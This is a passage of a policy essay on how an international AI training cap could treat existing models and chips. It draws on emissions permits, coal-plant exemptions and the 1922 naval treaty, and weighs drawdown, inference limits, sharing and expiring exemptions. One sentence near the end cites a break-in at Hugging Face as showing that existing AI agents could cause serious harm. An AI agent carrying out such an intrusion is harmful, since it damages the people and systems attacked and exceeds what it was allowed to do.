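Economists often defend free permits on the ground that they leave the incentive to cut emissions as it was. Suppose a power station receives 1,000 free permits, each of which covers one tonne of carbon dioxide and sells for €20. Every tonne it emits uses up a permit it could have sold. Its owner will therefore cut emissions wherever that costs less than €20 a tonne, just as he would if he had paid for the permits. The only difference is that he has received something worth €20,000. (This works only if later decisions don't affect the number of permits. If he would lose them by closing the station, he has a reason to keep it open.)

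Customers may still pay for permits that the owner got free. If the station keeps emitting 1,000 tonnes and electricity prices rise enough to cover €15 of each permit's price, customers pay €15,000 towards the permits. In the first years of the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, governments gave power companies most of their permits free, and the companies still raised their prices and made large windfall profits.

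A low cap on AI training could produce a similar windfall. Suppose a company charges $10 for a piece of work that costs it $4 in computing, and a rival is about to launch an equally good model that would push the price down to $6. If the cap stops the rival, the company keeps making $6 on each piece instead of $2. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year at one point in early 2026. If its prices were a tenth higher than they would otherwise have been, with the same sales, the difference would be worth nearly $3 billion a year. The gain would be much smaller wherever an open-weight model does the job well enough, and a cap above every existing model would produce little gain.

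The owner of an old model would have a stake in later changes to the rules, because its extra profit would last only as long as the cap stayed low and the old model stayed exempt. The holder of fixed permits is roughly indifferent to such changes. American power companies with exempt plants have fought hard to keep and widen their exemptions, and AI companies would have the same reason to do so. This might help a treaty survive, since companies that had opposed the cap would now profit from it. But they would also be likely to resist proposals to retire old models or raise the ceiling for newcomers. A tax on the windfall would reduce this problem without weakening the cap, and the principle that those who benefit should pay also supports one.

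### Strict rules for new plants

Since the 1970s, American law has required new coal-fired power plants to install pollution controls and exempted the plants that already existed. The main programme, New Source Review, requires new boilers but not old ones to limit sulphur dioxide, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). The equipment can cost more than $100 million per plant, so exempt plants became more valuable to their owners as soon as the rule took effect.

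Economic theory predicts that exempting older, dirtier plants from new rules may lead companies to keep them in service longer or run them harder, and that pollution will rise in the short run if the effect is large enough (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*). Some plants that seemed close to the end of their lives in 1970 were still running 45 years later. Huber (2019) calls the coal exemption the most notorious case of excessive relief for existing owners.

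The argument that exempting existing products harms society by delaying their replacement largely fails for the strongest AI models. A new coal plant is cleaner than an old one, so society loses when companies put off building it. The cap exists because the largest new AI models may be more dangerous than the old ones, so customers who stay with last year's model are doing what the cap's supporters want.

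The concern that exemptions keep less safe products in use applies better to safety rules. MIRI's draft exempts old models that nobody trains further from the testing and the approved-methods rule that larger new models face. A new model below the ceiling might be better at refusing to help with a cyberattack, but customers would have little reason to switch to it if the old one did their work better.

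The American programme also needed a rule for when an old plant becomes a new one. Its rules covered changes that increased a plant's emissions but not routine maintenance, so an owner who modernised a plant risked losing its exemption. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, found that the Bush administration's policy on such changes encouraged some useful modernisation but discouraged some that would otherwise have happened.

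MIRI's draft could discourage owners from fixing old models thoroughly, because small updates to an old model escape inspection and larger ones do not. Suppose an owner discovers that its model gives good advice on making a dangerous virus, and that only a larger round of training would remove the ability. The owner might settle for a smaller fix to avoid inspection. Governments could remove this incentive by testing every model that owners keep, changed or not.

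If a treaty made new chips hard to get, owners would run old, power-hungry ones for longer, as happened with coal plants. MIRI's allowance for replacing chips mostly avoids this.

Stricter rules for new facilities also keep competitors out. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, the economist Robert Stavins explains that existing firms gain when new facilities cost more to build, and that the burden falls on factories that don't exist yet. The argument is stronger for AI than for power stations. An electricity newcomer could pay for the pollution controls and build a plant as big as any of the old ones, but a low training cap would stop AI newcomers from matching the largest existing training runs at any price.

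Nash and Revesz conclude that grandfathering without significant limits creates bad incentives and can't be justified as fair. The exemption for existing models in MIRI's draft limits further training but has no end date.

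## How could existing stocks be reduced or shared?

Leading powers have occasionally agreed to give up part of an existing stock. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap finished battleships and others still under construction. Nobody has done anything like this for AI, but the naval negotiators had to settle questions that a drawdown of chips or models would also raise, such as how much each side gives up and what happens when old equipment wears out.

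### What the navies scrapped in 1922

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing how much tonnage each of the three largest navies should scrap. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States would scrap 15 ships under construction and 15 older ones, 846,000 tons in all, if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. After three months of bargaining, the Americans agreed to scrap 771,000 tons.

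The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists the 18 American, 22 British and ten Japanese capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the three navies could keep. They had to dispose of all their others, finished or not. Because the treaty listed the ships that could stay, any unlisted ship was illegal by default. An AI treaty could list the permitted old models in the same way.

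Each navy had six months to make its condemned ships useless for war, mainly by removing guns, ammunition and other equipment, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into practice targets. It could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship it kept, but it generally couldn't fit bigger guns. MIRI's limit on post-training similarly restricts upgrades to old models.

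The treaty also set ceilings on replacement tonnage: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion, but with a few exceptions no navy could start a new battleship for ten years. The governments gave up their right to start replacements from 1931 to 1936 in the London treaty of 1930 (reprinted by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

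The ceilings would eventually end Britain's lead over the United States but keep Japan in third place. Britain kept 580,450 tons at first and the United States 500,650, but the two were supposed to become equal as they replaced their ships. Japan's ceiling was three-fifths of theirs.

Britain and Japan welcomed the pause in building but objected to the ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Many Japanese officers wanted at least 70 percent of the American total. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted less because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. Japan also obtained a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new naval bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

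The dispute over the ratio returned in 1934, when Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same total for every major navy. The United States and Britain refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave. Notice from one government ended the treaty for all of them, so it lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later Japan started building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit for a single ship. The ratio had given the treaty's opponents a simple complaint to repeat for fifteen years, but it was not the only reason Japan left. By the time Japan gave notice, its armed forces had seized Manchuria and dominated its politics.

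The treaty also shifted competition to other types of warship. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, so the negotiators left the number of smaller warships unlimited, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). Each navy could also convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers, which later mattered more than battleships. If an AI treaty destroyed or banned only chips set aside for training, owners could similarly keep their chips by reassigning them to inference.

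### Proportional cuts and equal ceilings

Suppose the leader has chips equal to 14 million H100s, the follower has 2 million and a small country has 100,000. The first two figures roughly match the stocks of the United States and China at the end of 2025. The table compares three ways of cutting these stocks, one of which uses the American and Japanese naval ratio of five to three.

| Rule | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Small country keeps | Leader gives up |
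|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 14 million | 2 million | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Everyone halves | 7 million | 1 million | 50,000 | 50% |
| Ceilings of 5 million for the leader and 3 million for everyone else | 5 million | 2 million, with room for 1 million more | 100,000 | 64% |
| Equal ceiling of 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 100,000 | 86% |

A proportional cut destroys the most chips in the leading country but still leaves it with seven times as many as the second-place country. It also takes half the chips of a small country that had too few to be a concern. An equal ceiling removes the gap between the top two and takes nothing from the small country, which still has only one-twentieth as many chips as either of them. The small country could grow to the ceiling only if someone sold it the chips.

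Negotiators would also have to agree on what to count. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI) at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The gap in computing power is larger because the American chips are faster. If both countries kept the same number of chips, the United States would still have more computing power. A ceiling in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their computing power, would avoid this problem, much as the naval treaty defined a standard way to weigh a ship.

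Equal ceilings can also make cheating more dangerous, depending on how governments reach them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, which must find out and respond before then. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan assumes the main inputs, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

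This is a good argument against bringing the follower up to the leader's level. It is much weaker against bringing the leader down, because the follower would gain no chips and would catch up no faster. But the leader would have fewer chips to respond with.

### Retiring chips

The mildest way to reduce the number of chips is to let them wear out. Suppose AI chips last five years and the leader has 14 million, evenly spread in age. If the leader is not allowed to replace any until it reaches a ceiling of 2 million, it loses 2.8 million a year and reaches the ceiling after a little over four years. The follower can keep replacing its chips during that time. Nobody has to destroy a working chip, and customers have time to adjust.

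Inspectors could check that the leader was not replacing its chips by watching the few factories that make advanced chips, as they would under MIRI's draft anyway. But the leader's services would shrink or become slower and more expensive. The rule favours followers who already have chips or can buy them. A ban on replacement for everyone would leave the ratio between countries unchanged.

Retiring chips without replacing them also has a safety drawback. Old chips have weak security, and Scher and colleagues think it might take two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could monitor reliably from a distance. A leading state that couldn't buy new chips would have to keep using its old ones, unless engineers could retrofit them. A treaty could allow it to swap two old chips for one secure new chip, which would still reduce the total.

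Gan's model gives another reason to stop chip stocks from growing. In his example, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries pause. After two years, the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.7. He calculates that after about nineteen months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause was worth to at least one country. If the number of chips stayed constant or fell, the time available to respond would not shrink this way. MIRI's draft lets the council limit chip production but allows modest growth, which would slow the decline in response time without stopping it.

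### Switching chips off or destroying them

MIRI's draft already requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Inspectors can confirm from the site and its electricity use that the chips stay off. But an owner who had switched off a million chips could probably restart many of them within days if the treaty collapsed. This favours the leading states, which would have the most chips in reserve.

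Destroying chips is harder to reverse. Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage their parts without permission. Governments could use the same procedure to reduce existing stocks. Inspectors would check serial numbers against the register, watch the destruction and issue a certificate.

Scher and colleagues think the main advantage of destroying existing chips and the factories that supply them is a longer "breakout time", the time a country would need to build superhuman AI after deciding to break the agreement. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, so others could easily intervene. Destroying only the chips would give less time, because the factories could replace them.

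They still chose to keep the chips because existing AI has many safe uses, and they think inspectors can track chips well enough to prevent forbidden training. They therefore doubt that a longer breakout time clearly justifies giving up all AI chips. They also describe the decision as a compromise between safety and political viability, and say it may not strike the best balance.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at $500,000, or about $31,000 each. At that price, destroying 7 million H100-equivalents would cost about $220 billion, though many of the chips would be old and worth less. Scher and colleagues also note, when discussing moving chips to monitored sites, that the American government may take private property for public purposes if it pays for it. The same would apply to destroying chips.

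Destroying chips also makes any hidden ones more important. An undeclared cluster of 100,000 chips equals less than 1% of a declared stock of 14 million, but 10% of a stock of 1 million. A deep cut would therefore need better intelligence than a shallow one, and the country most suspicious of its rival's honesty would have the most reason to resist a deep cut.

### Limiting what old models do

A limit on inference would leave the models and chips in place but restrict their use. Under one method in MIRI's draft, inspectors could require slow network cables. This would make large training runs impractical because, with 2025 algorithms, chips need much faster connections for training than for inference. Inspectors could also limit how fast chips run. The draft uses these methods to separate inference from training, but stricter speed limits would reduce inference as well.

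To draw down existing stocks, governments could give each exempt model a yearly quota of computation that shrinks over time, while letting owners run approved new models without limit. The owner of a strong old model would lose part of its advantage each year, but a hospital that depended on the model could keep using it for the most important work. Newcomers would benefit most because the quota wouldn't apply to them. Chatbot customers would pay higher prices or use weaker models.

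Inspectors can check a quota on total computing relatively easily on the chips they inspect, but checking what a model is used for is much harder. Scher and colleagues note that it is easier to tell whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superhuman AI. AI companies already monitor their customers for attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss. If inspectors did this kind of monitoring, they would also see private conversations and business secrets.

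A limit on inference has the clearest safety benefit of all the drawdown options, since it can slow research that old models do. But it might push customers towards open-weight models on computers outside the inspection system. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which is about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Such a cluster could serve a small group that wanted to avoid inspection, though not millions of people.

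### Withdrawing and deleting models

Banning old models from monitored clusters would be more practical than requiring owners to delete them, because inspectors could never confirm that no copy survived. Owners would hand over digital fingerprints of their models when the treaty began, and inspectors could use these to check the models in use against a list of permitted ones. A company might still have a hidden copy on a storage drive, but it could not sell services from that copy on a large scale.

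This would hurt the owners of strong closed models most. Their customers would have to move to weaker models, and the owners would lose revenue they had expected. The treaty could let inspectors keep a sealed copy for research, as the naval treaty let each navy keep one condemned ship at a time for target practice.

Open-weight models make withdrawal much harder, because nobody can recall published weights. If a treaty withdrew only closed models, the best remaining models would be the open ones. Today's leaders would lose their advantage, while developers of strong open models, many of them Chinese, would keep much of their influence. The exception would also create a dangerous incentive for owners who expected to lose a closed model to publish its weights just before the deadline. To prevent this, the ban on running withdrawn models would have to cover both open and closed models on every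 monitored cluster. Governments could also forbid new releases of weights while they negotiated.

### Giving others access

A leader could let other countries use its models without handing over the weights. The owner would run the model and promise each country a certain amount of use at a fixed price. The owner's main expense would be computing time, and its revenue could rise. A government could test whether it was getting the model it had paid for by sending the same questions to the foreign and domestic versions and comparing the answers.

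MIRI suggests offering new members access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join, although its draft doesn't guarantee this kind of access. Control over access could also become a bargaining tool. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that the United States and its partners should set thresholds for training and control access to the inference layer, where users run finished models. That would use the same control to keep rivals out.

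Access alone wouldn't reassure a government that fears being cut off. A stronger promise would be to place a copy of the model in a data centre in a neutral country, under a rule that neither the owner nor the user could switch it off alone. A MIRI paper suggests moving important AI infrastructure to third countries so that others could seize it if its owner left the treaty. One site could serve both purposes, although a neutral host might be hard to find.

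The danger of sharing access to a model depends on how much control the user gets. If the owner keeps the weights and watches for misuse, access adds little risk beyond what existing customers pose. But a foreign ministry or army would not want an American company reading its requests, and unmonitored access would make misuse easier. If the treaty allowed distillation, users could also train their own models on the model's answers.

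### Shared computing and a joint project

Leaders could contribute chips to a common pool instead of sharing models. If the leader with 14 million H100-equivalents and the follower with 2 million each gave up 5 percent, the pool would have 800,000. If 190 countries had equal shares, each would get about 4,200, enough to train a model at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three days. Countries with almost no chips would benefit most, and they could also use the pool to run their own models.

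Inspectors could check a shared pool of chips more easily than separate national clusters. They could see what each country ran and repeat part of the work to confirm the country's declaration. Every run would remain under the same ceiling, so sharing would add less danger than letting each country build its own data centre. But the countries that hosted the chips could still shut others out, and many members would lack the engineers to use their share. MIRI's proposed ban on teaching restricted methods would make those engineers harder to train.

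MIRI's staged plan includes a similar proposal, but without numbers. In the second stage, governments would set up "pooled resource mechanisms" so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes. In the third, they would invest in shared research infrastructure.

A joint project could go further and build models above the ceiling on behalf of all its members. Governments that didn't trust each other to do this alone might trust a project they could all inspect. Leaders would have to contribute skilled staff and secret methods as well as chips, so a joint project would share more of the existing stocks than any other option. But the members would learn one another's methods, and one institution would hold the most dangerous models. The project might be worse than a national lead if a few governments controlled it or if its security failed. Scher and colleagues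 don't want such a project now. They mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, alongside years of success in making AI safe.

### A cap that starts high and tightens

Governments could set a high ceiling at first, so that followers could catch up, and lower it later. They could check each ceiling as they would an ordinary cap. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for two years, a follower that had enough chips might match an old leading model. When the ceiling fell to 10^24, the leader and the follower could both keep what they had built.

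China would probably benefit, and a few countries with rich state-backed developers might too. Kenya would not, because it has too few chips to train a model of that size in two years. The plan would therefore add a few countries to the group that keeps strong models, but that group would still be privileged. It would also encourage every country in the group to train as much as possible before the ceiling fell.

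This is the most dangerous option. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should set conservative limits now because developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Two more years of large training runs could produce the models that the treaty was meant to prevent. A variant would stop the leader at once and let the follower continue until it caught up. This would be fairer to the follower, but in Gan's model, rivals of equal ability have less time to respond to each other's cheating.

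Under most proposals, a cap would rise over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the ceiling in steps. That would let newcomers train larger models but would not affect existing ones. The leaders would resume from a better position unless the exemption for existing models had ended by then.

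### Rights that expire

A treaty could put an end date on the exemption for old models. Owners might, for example, run each one for three more years and then withdraw it unless it passed the tests that new models face. If the treaty allowed research, and that research made training three times as efficient each year, a new run of 10^24 FLOP would by then be as effective as one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP had been at the start. Customers would still lose capability when they switched to new models, but less than if they had switched on the first day.

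Inspectors would check the date as they would any other withdrawal. The owners would bear the cost, but they would know about it in advance and could plan for it. Newcomers would gain gradually. Finke points out that a fixed period is easy to verify and has good precedents, but that an expiry date gives interested parties an occasion to lobby. He is writing about the expiry of a whole agreement, but AI companies would have the same reason to lobby for their exemption.

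The default if governments can't agree would therefore be crucial. The two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty decides by consensus. If the exemption had no end date, either the United States or China could block a proposal to end it, which would protect owners. If it had an end date, either country could block an extension, which would work against owners. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be convenient occasions for these decisions, although members other than the United States and China can't vote on the result.

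The main safety risk is that a leading state might quit the agreement just before its rights expired. If it thought nobody would enforce MIRI's rule that departing members surrender their large clusters, gradually reducing the quota for old models would be safer, because the state would not lose all its rights at once.

### Have the models of 2026 changed the case?

In 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no need to limit the running of existing models, but said this would change if a model could cause catastrophic harm through its use or substantially automate AI development.

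There is more reason to worry about the automation of research than in 2025, though most of the evidence comes from the AI companies. The evidence of catastrophic harm is weaker. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that existing agents could cause serious harm, but the damage was far from catastrophic.

Waiting for proof would be a mistake, because a treaty meant to stop AI from automating AI research can't do much once that has happened. The 2026 models probably justify limits on inference inside the leading AI companies, especially for work on better AI. They don't justify withdrawing much weaker models such as GPT-4.

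Whether chips would also have to be given up depends mainly on whether inspectors can tell if a cluster is serving customers or doing forbidden research. If they can't, MIRI's draft arguably already requires the operator to switch the cluster off. Read strictly, the 2025 draft could therefore shut down some of the largest data centres, even though it was written to leave today's services running. The draft warned that the longer AI advanced before an agreement, the harder monitoring would be.

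Old models would matter much more under a later agreement. Gan describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts. Models kept through a five-year pause would then be able to do AI research almost by definition. Exempting existing models from any limits on their use might be tolerable for the models of 2023, but it would defeat the purpose of that pause.

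### Would the leaders sign?

The naval treaty shows that a leader will sometimes accept a drawdown, contrary to the most obvious objection. Britain had the strongest navy in the world at the end of the First World War, yet its government came to Washington for domestic political reasons as well as strategic ones, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The United States gave up more tonnage than Hughes asked any other country to give up.

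But battleships cost governments money, while AI models and chips earn it for companies. A finance minister in 1922 could see scrapping ships as a saving, whereas one today would expect giving up models or chips to reduce tax revenue and share prices, and perhaps to require compensation. Cheating was also less of a worry under the 1922 treaty, which had no inspectors, because battleships are hard to hide.

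Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, examine what the Washington treaty can teach the United States about its nuclear rivalry with China. *Tripartite Arms Control*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes their conclusion that the political conditions behind the treaty no longer exist and that the 1930s are a better comparison for the present. Their subject is nuclear weapons, but the same two governments would have to agree on AI caps.

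The leaders are therefore unlikely to accept an equal ceiling on chips. They might accept a smaller proportional cut or, probably more readily, a ban on replacing some of their chips. Limits on inference may be the most promising, since Amodei himself has proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. A leader that considered a rival's self-improving AI dangerous might accept limits on its own AI use to stop it. But these limits would do little for countries without strong models.

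### Does sharing spread the danger?

Sharing spreads the danger when it gives more people control over the weights of a strong model or over enough chips to train one. This is a serious objection to handing over closed weights and to a cap that starts high so that others can catch up. It also applies to a joint project with poor security.

The objection is much weaker against access and shared computing. A company that already sells a model worldwide adds little danger by guaranteeing the same service to a foreign health ministry, as long as it monitors misuse in the same way. A pool of inspected chips that can't train above the ceiling is safer than the same number of chips in national data centres. The objection doesn't apply at all to retiring chips or withdrawing closed models, which reduce the leaders' advantage without giving anyone new abilities.

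Refusing to share can also be dangerous, because a government that can use a strong model, and trusts that the service will continue, has less reason to build one in secret. A promise of continued service would have to hold during a political dispute with the country that owned the model, and a commercial contract might not.
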